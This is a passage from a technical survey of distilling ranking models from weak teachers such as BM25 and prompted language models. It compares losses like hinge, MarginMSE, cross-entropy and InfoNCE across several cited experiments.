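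The teacher's errors don't cancel out if it is wrong more often than right on inputs the student can recognise. When the altered Shakespeare teacher wrote either "tha" or "the", it wrote "tha" 61% of the time. Averaging more of its labels would only make a student more confident in "tha".

To estimate how much of the error will average out, an engineer can train several teachers on different samples of data and compare their answers. Where the teachers disagree, a vote or a random choice among them can remove many of the mistakes. A mistake that all the teachers share looks like a reliable label, so only a check against true answers will find it. This comparison isn't possible when the teacher is a fixed formula such as BM25.

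## Ranking experiments with keyword scorers and prompted language models as teachers

BM25 makes the same mistakes every time it scores the same queries and documents, but students trained on its labels have often ranked documents better than BM25 does. Their success depended on what the student took as input and how many labels it saw. It also seems to have depended on the loss, though the evidence for that is less clear.

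### Six million queries labelled by BM25

Dehghani and colleagues took just over six million queries from AOL search logs. BM25 ranked documents for these queries in two collections, Robust04 (528,000 news articles) and ClueWeb (50 million web pages). The top 1,000 documents for each query became the training data. The main experiments used human judgements only for testing.

The researchers compared three objectives. The first trains the student to match BM25's score for each document, using squared error. The second applies the hinge loss to pairs of documents, with a margin of 1 and student scores between −1 and 1. The third applies cross-entropy to pairs, with a soft label equal to document A's BM25 score divided by the sum of A's and B's scores. If BM25 gives A 12 points and B 8, the label is 0.6. Converting the gap of 4 with $\sigma$ would have given 0.98. The less extreme label limits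 the harm to the student when BM25 scores the wrong document much higher.

They combined each objective with three kinds of input. The first was a set of hand-made features, the quantities in BM25's formula, such as the document's length and the number of times it contains each query word. The second was a count of every word in the query and the document. The third used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, which the student learned during training along with a weight for each word's importance. The table shows MAP for all nine combinations. BM25 itself scored 0.2503 on Robust04 and 0.1021 on ClueWeb.

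| Collection and input | Score copying | Hinge on pairs | Cross-entropy on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust04, hand-made features | 0.1961 | 0.1940 | 0.2192 |
| Robust04, word counts | 0.2141 | 0.2213 | 0.2246 |
| Robust04, learned embeddings | 0.2423 | 0.2811 | 0.2837 |
| ClueWeb, hand-made features | 0.0689 | 0.0622 | 0.0702 |
| ClueWeb, word counts | 0.0701 | 0.0776 | 0.0894 |
| ClueWeb, learned embeddings | 0.1002 | 0.1306 | 0.1387 |

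Only the pairwise objectives with learned embeddings outperformed BM25. Score copying with embeddings was significantly worse than BM25 on Robust04 and about equal to it on ClueWeb. Dehghani and colleagues explain that a student learning only which document ranks higher doesn't have to reproduce imperfect scores exactly.

The input mattered at least as much as the objective. On Robust04, replacing hand-made features with embeddings raised the hinge student's MAP by 0.087. With embeddings, replacing score copying with hinge raised MAP by 0.039. With hand-made features, the same change slightly lowered MAP on both collections.

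Cross-entropy was ahead of hinge in every row, but the two students had different designs. The hinge student scores one document at a time, so it needs 2,000 scores to rank 2,000 candidates. Dehghani and colleagues report that hinge worked best among the pairwise losses they tried with this design, but they give no figures for the others. The cross-entropy student takes two documents at once and outputs the probability that one should rank above the other. To rank the same 2,000 candidates, it compares every document with every other, about four million comparisons, and averages the results for each document. Cross-entropy's small lead could therefore come from the loss, the soft labels or the averaging.

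### Students that failed to copy BM25

The students with hand-made features had all the information they needed to compute BM25, so a perfect copy of it would have scored 0.2503. All three scored well below that. Their loss quickly dropped almost to zero on the training queries, but not on the validation queries. BM25 had labelled the validation queries too, so the students had failed to reproduce its rankings on new queries. They had memorised their training examples instead of learning the teacher's rule. Dropout and other standard remedies did not solve the problem.

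The students with embeddings did not overfit in this way, and they learned useful embeddings from BM25. When Dehghani and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy student's embeddings with fixed ones from a large news collection, MAP on Robust04 fell from 0.2837 to 0.1880. The learned importance weights also closely followed each word's rarity, although the student had no direct information about it.

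A student trained on the rankings of BM25, a word-matching formula, can learn to look beyond matching words, probably because documents contain many words besides those in the query. Articles that BM25 ranks highly for "heart attack" often also mention "infarction" or "cardiac". Over millions of queries, the student can learn that these words go together, even though BM25 gave no points for them.

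However, the experiment did not test BM25's worst mistakes. A document that contains none of the query's words would not normally appear in the training lists or in the test, where the students only reordered the 2,000 documents that BM25 ranked highest. The gains come from better ordering among documents that share some words with the query.

BM25 was a weak teacher only in that it was less flexible than the student, which had no ranking ability before it was trained on BM25's labels. The same kind of network trained on the human judgements alone reached a MAP of 0.1790 on Robust04, far below BM25, because a few hundred queries were too few to train it. The performance gap recovered is meaningless for this experiment because its denominator would be negative. Training on BM25's labels first and the human judgements afterwards gave the best result, 0.2912.

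### Fewer labels and faster overfitting

Haddad and Ghosh (2019), in *Learning More From Less*, tried to train with only 100,000 queries. Their teacher was query likelihood, another word-counting formula, which scores a document by how probable the query's words are given the words in the document. They trained on the teacher's top ten documents for each query and some random documents from the rest of Robust04.

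The student trained with the hinge loss soon began to overfit, and its ranking quality on human-judged test queries fell as training continued. Haddad and Ghosh suggest that each wrong label did more harm than in the earlier study because each query had far fewer pairs.

Reducing the hinge margin from 1 to 0.1 improved the student. Haddad and Ghosh attribute the improvement to less overfitting, which is consistent with how the margin works. With the smaller margin, the loss reaches zero sooner, once the student scores the teacher's choice only 0.1 higher. The symmetry of the hinge loss is unlikely to be the reason, because a hinge loss with margin $\varepsilon$ is symmetric only for gaps between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and a smaller margin narrows that range.

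They then tried two remedies. The noise-aware method uses four word-matching formulas to order each pair of documents. A statistical model estimates each formula's accuracy from how often the formulas agree, without any true labels, and combines their orderings into a probability. For the query "town of davie post office", the method gave a label near 0.5 to a pair of documents about people named Davie, because neither was a good answer.

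The influence-aware method uses 50 human-judged queries to find harmful training pairs. For each pair, it estimates how much the loss on the judged queries would change if the pair were removed:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(\text{judged})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(\text{pair}).$$

Here $n$ is the number of training pairs, $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's last-layer weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. A negative value means removing the pair should lower the loss on the judged queries. One of the most harmful pairs was for the query "pictures of easter mice", where the teacher ranked an article about computer mice above one about pictures suggestive of Easter. Haddad and Ghosh used this method to remove about half the training pairs and retrained the student on the rest.

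Both remedies used cross-entropy, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of better labels from that of a different loss. The noise-aware labels are probabilities, which the hinge loss would reduce to hard labels. The influence formula needs second derivatives, and those of the hinge loss are zero everywhere except at its corner, where they don't exist. The table shows nDCG@10 for each student alone and after Haddad and Ghosh mixed its scores with the teacher's. The teacher alone scored 0.3843.

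| Student | Alone | Mixed with the teacher's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge, one teacher | 0.2610 | 0.3881 |
| Cross-entropy, noise-aware | 0.2886 | 0.3952 |
| Cross-entropy, influence-aware | 0.2966 | 0.4008 |

None of the students outperformed the teacher alone, so the teacher was the stronger model in this experiment, and the students were useful only as a supplement to it. Haddad and Ghosh also trained a hinge student on the majority vote of the four formulas, and it did about as well as the student with one teacher. All four formulas rely on matching words, and a vote can't remove mistakes that they share.

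### Correcting BM25 with a few human judgements

In *Fidelity-Weighted Learning*, Dehghani, Mehrjou and colleagues (2017) used a small set of human judgements to correct BM25's labels throughout the training data. They first trained a student on BM25's labels, which taught it a useful way to represent queries and documents. They then fitted a Gaussian process to the human judgements, using the student's representation as input. A Gaussian process gives each prediction an uncertainty, which grows as the input gets further from the judged examples.

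The Gaussian process relabelled all the training data, and the student trained again on the new labels. An uncertain label had less effect because the researchers multiplied the learning rate by

$$e^{-\beta\,\Sigma},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the uncertainty of the label and $\beta$ is a constant. With $\beta = 1$, which worked best, a label with an uncertainty of 0.1 keeps 90% of its effect and one with an uncertainty of 2 keeps 14%. Where the Gaussian process knows little, the student therefore stays close to what it learned from BM25.

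| Training | MAP, Robust04 | MAP, ClueWeb |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 itself | 0.2503 | 0.1021 |
| Human judgements only | 0.1790 | 0.0782 |
| BM25's labels only | 0.2702 | 0.1297 |
| BM25's labels, then human judgements | 0.2810 | 0.1346 |
| BM25's labels, then corrected labels | 0.2980 | 0.1386 |
| The same, weighted by certainty | 0.3124 | 0.1472 |

The corrected labels helped more than the human judgements alone, probably because the Gaussian process applied what it learned from those judgements to many more queries. Weighting the labels by certainty helped further. These gains come from information about where BM25 is wrong, which changing the loss cannot provide.

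The researchers also tried word-matching formulas that were better or worse than BM25. Better formulas produced better students, but those students improved on their formulas by a smaller percentage.

Results also vary between studies. In this table, the student trained only on BM25's labels reached 0.2702 on Robust04, while the 2017 study reported 0.2837 for a student of broadly the same design. That difference is five times the gap between hinge and cross-entropy in the earlier table, so the earlier table is weak evidence about which of those two losses is better.

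### Students that already know language

The students described so far began with little or no knowledge of language. BERT, a neural network trained on large amounts of ordinary text before any ranking task, is much closer to the strong student in the weak-to-strong experiments. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Passage Ranking with Weak Supervision*, trained BERT with the hinge loss on BM25's labels for three question-answering datasets. They treated BM25's top passage for each question as relevant and the bottom half of its list as irrelevant, and left out the passages in between.

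They also combined BM25 with three other sources of labels. One was a similar word-matching formula, and the other two measured the similarity between sentence representations from pretrained networks. A statistical model estimated each source's accuracy and combined their votes. The table gives MAP as a percentage.

| Dataset | BM25 | Student of BM25 | Student of four sources | Student of true labels |
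|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiPassageQA | 53.73 | 57.25 | 59.67 | 73.55 |
| InsuranceQA | 28.60 | 32.25 | 34.16 | 45.32 |
| MS MARCO | 16.27 | 18.65 | 20.36 | 34.53 |

BM25 was the weaker model here, since the same student did far better when trained on true labels. Students trained on BM25's labels outperformed it on every dataset, but they recovered only 18%, 22% and 13% of the gap between BM25 and the student trained on true labels.

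The labels help explain why the gains were modest. BM25's top passage was relevant for 48% of the training questions in WikiPassageQA, 31% in MS MARCO and only 22% in InsuranceQA. InsuranceQA has about 500 candidate passages per question, so when the top passage is wrong, the training pair usually consists of two irrelevant passages. Neither order is correct, but BM25 always ranks the passage with more matching words higher, so these pairs teach the student to match words even when that doesn't lead to an answer.

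On WikiPassageQA, a majority vote of the four sources produced a better student (a MAP of 62.58) than the estimated accuracies did, and on MS MARCO the two methods did equally well. The vote failed on InsuranceQA, where it gave equal weight to a similarity measure that put a relevant passage first for only 4% of the questions. The resulting student had a MAP of 29.66, worse than the student trained on BM25 alone. Weighting each training pair by the confidence in its labels made no significant difference. Xu and colleagues used the hinge loss throughout, so their results don't show whether another loss would have recovered more of the gap.

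### Reusing the student as the next teacher

If a student ranks documents better than BM25, its scores should make better labels. Lien and colleagues tested this with BERT and a similar network called RoBERTa. They trained a student on BM25's labels, used it to rescore the same training passages, and trained a new student on the new scores. They repeated this until the results stopped improving. Each new student started from the original pretrained weights, because the previous student tended to overfit when trained further.

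The experiments compared several ways of choosing the next teacher. In self-labelling, each network learns from its own previous version. In cross-labelling, BERT and RoBERTa learn from each other. In a combined method, each network finishes self-labelling before the two exchange labels. In the greedy method, both networks learn from both sets of labels in each round, and the best version of each becomes a teacher in the next round. The table shows nDCG@10 on WikiPassageQA, where BM25 scored 0.5374.

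| Source of labels | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 only | 0.6345 | 0.6316 |
| Self-labelling | 0.6895 | 0.7310 |
| Cross-labelling | 0.7052 | 0.7007 |
| Combined | 0.7669 | 0.7519 |
| Greedy | 0.7492 | 0.7685 |

In the best cases, the later rounds added at least as much as the first. The gains were smaller on ANTIQUE, a collection of everyday questions, where BM25 scored 0.3675 and BERT scored 0.3981 after one round and 0.4337 at best. Lien and colleagues hoped exchanging labels would keep the networks from overfitting to their own mistakes, but cross-labelling alone helped BERT and made RoBERTa worse than self-labelling did. The greedy method also needs a small human-labelled validation set to choose the best versions.

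The teacher was weaker than its student only in the first round, when the teacher was BM25. In every later round, it was a network about as strong as its student. Repeating the process can remove mistakes that one student makes by chance, but a mistake that every student has learned from BM25 will remain in the new labels.

All these students trained with the hinge loss, which ignores the size of the teacher's score gaps. Lien and colleagues used some of that information by giving more weight to queries where the teacher's top scores were widely spread, a common sign that a ranking is good. The weight applies to a whole query, so a pair that the teacher got confidently wrong is weighted the same as the query's other pairs.

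### How prompted language models supply labels

A large language model can match a query about heart attacks to a page about myocardial infarction, so it avoids the main defect of BM25. It can produce ranking labels by judging relevance, ordering a list, or writing queries for existing documents.

To get a relevance score, an engineer can ask the model whether a document answers the query and compare the probabilities of the two possible replies. Li and Gaussier (2022), in *Domain Adaptation for Dense Retrieval through Self-Supervision by Pseudo-Relevance Labeling*, label documents with a version of the language model T5 that has been trained to reply "true" or "false". If $z_{\text{true}}$ and $z_{\text{false}}$ are the model's raw scores for the two words, the relevance score is

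$$\frac{e^{z_{\text{true}}}}{e^{z_{\text{true}}}+e^{z_{\text{false}}}} = \sigma(z_{\text{true}}-z_{\text{false}}).$$

MarginMSE gives different results depending on whether the student learns from these probabilities or from the raw scores behind them. Suppose two documents have probabilities of 0.999 and 0.990, and two others have 0.55 and 0.45. The second pair is farther apart in probability (0.10 versus 0.009), but the first pair is farther apart in raw score (2.3 versus 0.4). The hinge loss gives the same result either way because the order doesn't change.

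Grades are a finer alternative to yes-or-no judgments. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) gives the model 20 documents in one prompt and reads off its probabilities for the grades 0 to 3 on each document. A document's score is its average grade weighted by these probabilities, so probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give a score of 2. With Qwen3-4B, an untrained four-billion-parameter model, this method gave an average nDCG@10 of 0.369 over 18 collections, compared with 0.337 using only the most probable grade.

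Alternatively, the model can list the documents' numbers from best to worst. This gives an order but no scores, so an engineer who wanted to use MarginMSE would have to make up the differences between scores. The model may also leave a document out or list it twice.

In query writing, a model takes a document and writes a query that the document answers. The document and its new query then serve as a relevant pair. InPars and Promptagator, two systems from 2022, show a large language model a few examples of documents with suitable queries. An earlier method, QGen, uses a query writer trained on existing data and treats the other documents in the training batch as irrelevant.

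These labels are wrong when the query doesn't fit its document. For a passage about a drug's side effects, the model might write a query about the correct dose, which a different passage answers. GPL, a method that Li and Gaussier build on, can correct such mistakes. It retrieves passages similar to the original, and a reranker scores the original and the alternatives for the generated query. MarginMSE then trains the student to match the differences between these scores. If the reranker gives the original passage 2 points and an alternative 5, the target difference is −3, so the student learns to prefer the alternative. A hinge loss that treated the original passage as correct would train the student to prefer the original.

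GPL's teacher is stronger than its student, though. The reranker reads the query and passage together, while the student is a faster model that processes them separately and is usually less accurate on new subjects. Even a strong teacher can be hard to copy. Li and Gaussier found that MarginMSE was sometimes unstable with the three-billion-parameter T5 as the teacher, and they attribute this to the large difference between T5 and their small student. They added a smaller reranker as an alternative teacher.

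Generated queries may also differ from the ones people type, so Li and Gaussier trained GPL's students further on real queries, using the top documents from BM25 and T5 as relevant examples. This improved the results.

### Mistakes that depend on the prompt

When a language model scores several documents in one prompt, the order of the documents affects their scores. Frohmann and colleagues shuffled the same 100 documents and measured how often two shuffles led a model to rank a given pair in a different order. This happened for about 30% of pairs with the untrained Qwen3-4B and about 40% with RankZephyr, a model that writes out a ranked list.

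The order of candidate replies also affects the labels that train chat models. On four sets of questions with several replies each, reordering the replies switched Qwen3-4B's choice between correct and wrong for 65% of the questions. Averaging its scores over ten orders raised accuracy from 68.0% to 73.7%.

If an engineer shuffles the documents separately for each prompt, their positions are unrelated to their content, and the resulting mistakes behave much like random noise. If the documents always appear in BM25's order, the mistakes can become systematic. Frohmann and colleagues found one such case when they split BM25's top 100 into five prompts of 20, with the best candidates together in one prompt and the worst in another. A grade of 2 then meant something different in each prompt. Spreading the high- and low-ranked documents evenly across the prompts instead raised nDCG@10 from 0.370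 to 0.422 without any training.

Ties are another problem. When Frohmann and colleagues had GPT-5.4 assign whole-number grades, nearly half of all document pairs tied. In the usual formula for the hinge loss, a tied pair doesn't change the student because the teacher's preference is the sign of its score gap, which is zero. MarginMSE and the soft cross-entropy loss instead train the student to score the two documents equally, which is harmful if one is clearly better and the grades were too coarse to show it.

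If the software breaks ties by input order, that order affects the labels. GPT-5.4's nDCG@10 was 0.511 when tied documents stayed in their input order and 0.468 when the tie-break ignored it. Some of GPT-5.4's apparent quality therefore came from the first-stage BM25 ranking, and a student trained on rankings that keep ties in input order would partly learn from BM25.

### Can a model learn from its own unstable labels?

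In their main experiments, Frohmann and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on labels from an untrained copy of itself, so the teacher and student started out equally strong. The student learned to match the teacher's average grades by squared error, and its nDCG@10 rose from 0.370 to 0.449. Averaging the untrained model's scores over ten orders gave 0.465.

A student can gain from such labels because many of the teacher's mistakes depend on incidental details of the prompt, which vary from query to query. The student learns the part of the grade that depends on the document more easily than it learns these mistakes. The results also show that copying scores isn't always a poor objective. BM25 scores are on their own scale, but here the teacher and student both used grades from 0 to 3.

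Frohmann and colleagues also trained a student with an added penalty for scoring the same document differently in different orders. This student outperformed the untrained model by 0.089 with the original split between prompts and by 0.052 with the even one, so part of the improvement came from overcoming the poor original split.

Averaging the teacher's labels over ten orders made the student slightly better than using labels from a single order (0.455 compared with 0.449) and much more stable. The share of pairs that changed order fell from 21% to 13%. With the penalty, the share fell to 8%, even though the teacher's labels came from only one order.

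### The better-looking teacher trained the worse student

Frohmann and colleagues also compared two ways of producing labels with the same model. One teacher scored each document in a separate prompt, so document order could not affect the scores, while the other scored 20 documents at a time. When both were tested directly on MS MARCO, the first teacher ranked the known relevant passages higher.

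The teacher that labelled one document at a time produced worse students than the teacher that labelled 20 at a time. When the students learned from one document at a time, those trained on the 20-document labels scored 0.029 higher in nDCG@10 and did better on 17 of the 18 collections. When the students learned from 20 documents at a time, those trained on the 20-document labels scored 0.010 higher and did better on 13 collections. At test time, all the students scored one document at a time. Both teachers were the same base model as the student, so the experiment compared labelling methods, not weak and strong models.

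Frohmann and colleagues checked whether the difference came from the spread of the scores. They kept the one-at-a-time teacher's order but replaced its scores with the other teacher's, so the top document got the highest score, the second document the second highest, and so on. Students trained on these labels were still worse by about 0.03.

The direct test may have been misleading. Most MS MARCO queries have only one passage marked as relevant, so the test mainly measures where the teacher places that passage. A student learns from all the candidates' scores, including those of unmarked relevant passages. A teacher that sees 20 documents together can compare them and may grade the unmarked ones more consistently. Frohmann and colleagues did not test this explanation. Each comparison also used a single training run, although the advantage on 17 of 18 collections is unlikely to be due to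 chance in the test data.

The ranking experiments also compared eight language models as teachers. Teachers with more accurate labels tended to produce better students (a correlation of 0.81), and so did teachers whose grades depended less on a document's position (0.85). But the more accurate teachers' grades also tended to depend less on position, and eight teachers are too few to separate the two effects.

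An engineer choosing between prompted teachers should therefore test the students as well as the labels. A trial doesn't need the full training set. When Frohmann and colleagues used labels from a single order, the student models came close to their final quality after about 3,000 labelled queries, a tenth of the total.

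## Ranking experiments that compare losses directly

Several studies vary the loss while keeping the data and the student's design largely fixed. Nearly all use a strong reranker as the teacher, so they mainly show how each loss performs on labels that are mostly right.

### How MarginMSE came about

Hofstätter and colleagues wanted to distil a slow, accurate reranker into faster models of different designs. The slow model gave relevant passages positive scores and irrelevant ones, on average, negative scores. One fast model, TK, gave both kinds negative scores on average, and two others gave both kinds high scores. Copying the teacher's scores would have forced a student out of its natural range, so MarginMSE compares only the gaps between the scores for relevant and irrelevant passages.

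Each training example contained one passage labeled relevant and one presumed irrelevant. MarginMSE doesn't use these labels, so if the teacher scores the "irrelevant" passage higher, the student learns the reversed order. The teacher reversed the order in a few percent of the examples, with small gaps between the two scores. Hofstätter and colleagues looked at a few dozen of these and found that the teacher was usually right. They saw no need to add the original labels to the loss, because the teachers' rankings already matched nearly all of them. With BM25 as the teacher, many more of the reversals would be mistakes.

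They compared MarginMSE with pointwise squared error and weighted RankNet. Weighted RankNet keeps the order in the original labels and uses the size of the teacher's gap only to weight each pair. The table shows nDCG@10 on MS MARCO.

| Student | No teacher | Weighted RankNet | Pointwise squared error | MarginMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColBERT (one vector per word) | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.428 | 0.431 |
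| DistilBERT (one vector per text) | 0.373 | 0.384 | 0.387 | 0.388 |
| TK (small network, no BERT) | 0.384 | 0.387 | 0.394 | 0.398 |

MarginMSE was the best loss for every student, but it beat pointwise squared error by at most 0.004. Distilling with MarginMSE instead of training without a teacher gave a larger gain, about 0.014. The comparison did not include the hinge loss or KL divergence.

Matching gaps is not always better than matching scores. In *Best Practices for Distilling Large Language Models into BERT*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2024) distilled a seven-billion-parameter model into a six-layer BERT for a commercial search engine. They trained the students on 47 million query-document pairs that only the teacher had labelled. The table gives nDCG@5 and the positive-negative ratio, the number of correctly ordered document pairs divided by the number of incorrectly ordered ones.

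| Loss | Positive-negative ratio | nDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise squared error | 3.534 | 0.8496 |
| MarginMSE | 3.554 | 0.8460 |
| Pointwise plus 0.4 × MarginMSE | 3.593 | 0.8536 |
| Teacher | 3.643 | 0.8793 |

MarginMSE ordered slightly more pairs correctly than pointwise squared error, but pointwise squared error did better at the top of the list. Combining them worked best on both measures. Pointwise squared error gives a weight of 0.5 each to errors in the gap between two scores and errors in their sum. Adding 0.4 × MarginMSE raises the gap's weight to 0.9 and leaves the sum's at 0.5. The three losses therefore differ only in how much the sum counts relative to the gap, and an intermediate weight worked best. The differences in results are small, since ratios of correctly to incorrectly ordered pairs of 3.534 and 3.593 correspond to 77.9% and 78.2% of pairs in the right order.

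### Hinge and squared error with the same target gaps

*Yuanbao-Reranker* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared the hinge loss with squared error more directly, using the same teacher, data and target gaps for both. The teacher, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, had eight billion parameters, and the student had 0.6 billion. The training data was 2.75 million groups, each with a query, a relevant document and three irrelevant ones of varying difficulty.

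Every version of the student learned from the true labels through cross-entropy. The distilled versions added a second loss, with a weight of 0.1, on pairs of documents from the same group. If the teacher's gap is $m$ and the student's gap in the same direction is $u$, the two options are

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \min(m,4)-u\bigr) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bigl(\min(m,4)-u\bigr)^2.$$

This hinge loss takes its margin from the teacher, capped at 4, instead of using a fixed margin of 1. The second formula is MarginMSE with the same cap. A tie threshold removes pairs whose teacher gap is 0.2 or less. If the teacher scores any irrelevant document above the relevant one, masking removes the whole group from the distillation loss, but its true labels still count.

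The table shows nDCG@10, multiplied by 100 and averaged over five benchmarks covering Chinese, English, multilingual, long-document and code search. The teacher scored 72.68.

| Training of the 0.6B student | Average |
|---|---|
| True labels only, no distillation | 69.20 |
| Squared error on capped gaps | 63.94 |
| Hinge, relevant-irrelevant pairs only | 69.69 |
| Hinge, all pairs | 70.43 |

Squared error made the student 5.26 points worse than no distillation at all, and Xu and colleagues give two explanations. One is that squared error conflicts with the true labels. Cross-entropy keeps widening the gap between relevant and irrelevant documents. Once the gap passes 4, the hinge loss has no further effect, but squared error pushes the gap back toward 4. For example, if the relevant document scores 5 and an irrelevant one scores −5, the cross-entropy gradient on each score is only about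 0.007. The squared error has a slope of 12, which is still 0.2 after averaging over the group's six pairs and applying the weight of 0.1.

Their other explanation is that capped gaps can be inconsistent. If the teacher gives three documents the scores 2, −1 and −4, the gaps are 3 between the first two, 3 between the last two and 6 between the first and last. The cap reduces the 6 to 4. No student can match all three gaps, because the two gaps of 3 add up to 6. The hinge loss avoids this because it only requires gaps of at least 3, 3 and 4, which the teacher's own scores satisfy.

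The contradiction alone would not change the ranking in this example. The squared error is lowest with scores of 2.33, 0 and −2.33, which keep the documents in the right order, with gaps of 2.33, 2.33 and 4.67. More generally, if every pair in a group counts equally, the best score for each document is the average of its capped gaps to all the documents in the group, counting its gap to itself as zero. This average is always higher for a document with a higher teacher score, so a student that can fit any scores would keep the teacher's order. The conflict with the labels is therefore more likely to be the main cause of the fall.

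A run with uncapped gaps could have tested this, but the ablation did not include one. Uncapped gaps are always consistent with one another, and using them would also have made the loss closer to MarginMSE. The result is therefore strong evidence against combining squared error with a cap and true labels, but weak evidence against MarginMSE itself. Each version was also trained only once. A fall of more than five points is unlikely to be chance, but the half-point gain from hinge on relevant-irrelevant pairs might be.

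The losses also had little teacher noise to handle. Xu and colleagues kept only irrelevant documents that the teacher scored more than one point below the relevant document. The teacher and the labels should therefore agree on the relevant document in every group, which leaves the masking rule almost nothing to remove. The version without distillation also benefited from this screening.

The hinge loss gained most from the pairs of irrelevant documents. On 1,000 new groups, the students with and without distillation both scored the relevant document above the irrelevant one in 99.7% of pairs. The undistilled student put the three irrelevant documents in the teacher's order in 36.4% of groups, compared with 69.7% for the student trained with the hinge loss on all pairs. The student could not have learned this order from the true labels, which mark all three documents as irrelevant. But replacing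 three random irrelevant documents with three screened ones helped more than distillation, adding 1.99 points compared with 1.23 for the hinge loss.

Xu and colleagues used the same method to train larger students, then merged each one with related models by averaging their weights. Before merging, the eight-billion-parameter student scored 73.34, above the 72.68 of its equally large teacher. The four-billion-parameter student scored 72.64 before merging, just below the teacher, and 73.63 after. These students also learned from true labels and newly generated queries, and the loss comparison covered only the smallest student, so it is unclear how much the hinge loss contributed.

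### Capped margins and a weak teacher's mistakes

Suppose a weak teacher wrongly scores document B above document A by 6. According to the formula, the capped hinge loss would push the student with a slope of −1 until the student scored B above A by 4. The ordinary hinge loss would stop pushing at a lead of 1, and MarginMSE at a lead of 6. If the teacher wrongly preferred B by only 0.2, the tie threshold would remove the pair, so the mistake wouldn't affect the student.

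The ten look-alike pairs from the earlier section on losses are a harder test. When the teacher orders seven pairs correctly by a gap of 1 and three wrongly by a gap of 6, training with the capped hinge loss settles at a gap of 1 in the correct direction. When the teacher orders four correctly by 6 and six wrongly by 0.2, the threshold removes the six wrong labels and the gap settles at 4, also in the correct direction. Of the losses in the earlier comparison, only forward KL got both cases right, and it got the first right only narrowly.

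The capped hinge loss succeeds in the second case only because of the threshold. If the six wrong gaps were 0.3 instead of 0.2, they would all count, and the student would learn a gap of 0.3 in the wrong direction. The values 0.2 and 4 suit the scores of one reranker, so an engineer using BM25 would have to choose new ones. The masking rule requires true labels, which are often missing when the teacher is weak.

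### A comparison of 162 training runs

Morand, Vast and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Encoder-only Cross-Encoders*, trained nine pretrained networks, with 17 to 184 million parameters, as rerankers. They trained each network three times with each of six losses, for 162 runs. Three losses used the human labels in MS MARCO. MarginMSE used scores that Hofstätter and colleagues had published from a group of three rerankers. DistillRankNet and ADR-MSE used lists of 50 passages ranked by the language model RankZephyr. DistillRankNet applies hard-label cross-entropy to every pair in the list, and ADR-MSE penalises squared differences between the student's and teacher's ranks.

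The table shows each loss's average rank across all networks and types of test, where 1 is best. The other columns give nDCG@10 for ELECTRA, a BERT-like network that did best overall.

| Loss | Source of labels | Average rank | MS MARCO | TREC 2019 | BEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | People | 1.57 | 0.477 | 0.752 | 0.507 |
| MarginMSE | Three rerankers | 2.80 | 0.475 | 0.740 | 0.514 |
| DistillRankNet | Language model | 3.52 | 0.441 | 0.770 | 0.491 |
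| ADR-MSE | Language model | 3.74 | 0.441 | 0.765 | 0.493 |
| Hinge, margin 1 | People | 3.78 | 0.456 | 0.727 | 0.491 |
| Cross-entropy on single passages | People | 5.59 | 0.447 | 0.699 | 0.449 |

Morand and colleagues place InfoNCE and MarginMSE in a top group and hinge in a middle group, but MarginMSE leads hinge by only 0.98 in average rank, and their significance test requires a difference of 1.45. They also report that some losses are statistically equivalent, but they define equivalence as a difference of less than 0.05 in nDCG@10, and most neighbouring losses in the table differ by less than that.

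In this comparison, the hinge students learned from human labels, while the MarginMSE students learned from a strong teacher, so MarginMSE's lead could come from the teacher rather than the loss. The learning rates could also matter, because Morand and colleagues chose them using only cross-entropy on single passages.

The results also depend on the test. With ELECTRA, the students taught by the language model were worst on MS MARCO but best on TREC 2019, a small set of queries for which people judged many more passages. The MS MARCO test may favour students trained on the same incomplete labels. Across all nine networks, InfoNCE did at least as well as MarginMSE on MS MARCO, while MarginMSE did better on BEIR.

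### Harder negatives and false negatives

The hinge loss's middling result came partly from its training passages. The hinge students had learned to distinguish relevant passages from irrelevant ones that BM25 retrieved. The InfoNCE students were trained on harder cases, seven passages from the top 500 results of ColBERTv2, a neural retriever. Morand and colleagues therefore retrained three of the networks with the hinge loss on the harder passages.

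With these passages, the hinge loss often matched or outperformed distillation from the language model. On collections unrelated to the training data, the 150-million-parameter network Ettin-150M scored 0.56 with hinge and 0.53 with either language-model loss. InfoNCE still did best when it drew its passages from the same top 500.

When Morand and colleagues drew the irrelevant passages from ColBERTv2's top 50 instead, InfoNCE fell from among the best losses to the worst in every type of test. They attribute the drop to false negatives, which are more common near the top of a good retriever's results. This fits InfoNCE's gradient, which is strongest on the highest-scoring passages labelled irrelevant. The losses that used the language model's rankings had no such drop on the same passages, probably because the language model can rank an unmarked relevant passage highly. They did not test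 the hinge loss this way, so their experiment doesn't show whether false negatives harm it less than InfoNCE.

False negatives may be only part of the explanation. Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Hard Negatives* that a narrow choice of passages can do harm even with a strong teacher's soft labels. They trained small retrievers on scores from Qwen3-Reranker-8B, using either forward KL or MarginMSE. For each query, they started with 200 presumed irrelevant passages, half from the top search results and half random, and chose eight using one of six methods.

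The table shows results on MS MARCO for coCondenser, a student with extra pretraining for search. The measure is mean reciprocal rank (MRR@10), which gives a query 1 point if its first relevant passage ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on down to tenth.

| Choice of eight passages | Forward KL | MarginMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Highest teacher scores | 0.255 | 0.006 |
| Top of the search results | 0.276 | 0.150 |
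| Middle teacher scores | 0.290 | 0.282 |
| Lowest teacher scores | 0.178 | 0.251 |
| Random | 0.295 | 0.287 |
| Spread across the teacher's scores | 0.313 | 0.307 |

MarginMSE almost completely failed on the eight passages with the highest teacher scores. Jang and colleagues had rescaled the teacher's scores to run from 0 to 1 for each query, and these passages covered a range of only 0.1 on average. With gaps this small, a student can come close to matching them by giving every passage the same score, which makes it useless for search. But such a student would also come close to minimizing the KL loss, so the formulas alone don't explain why KL performed so much better.

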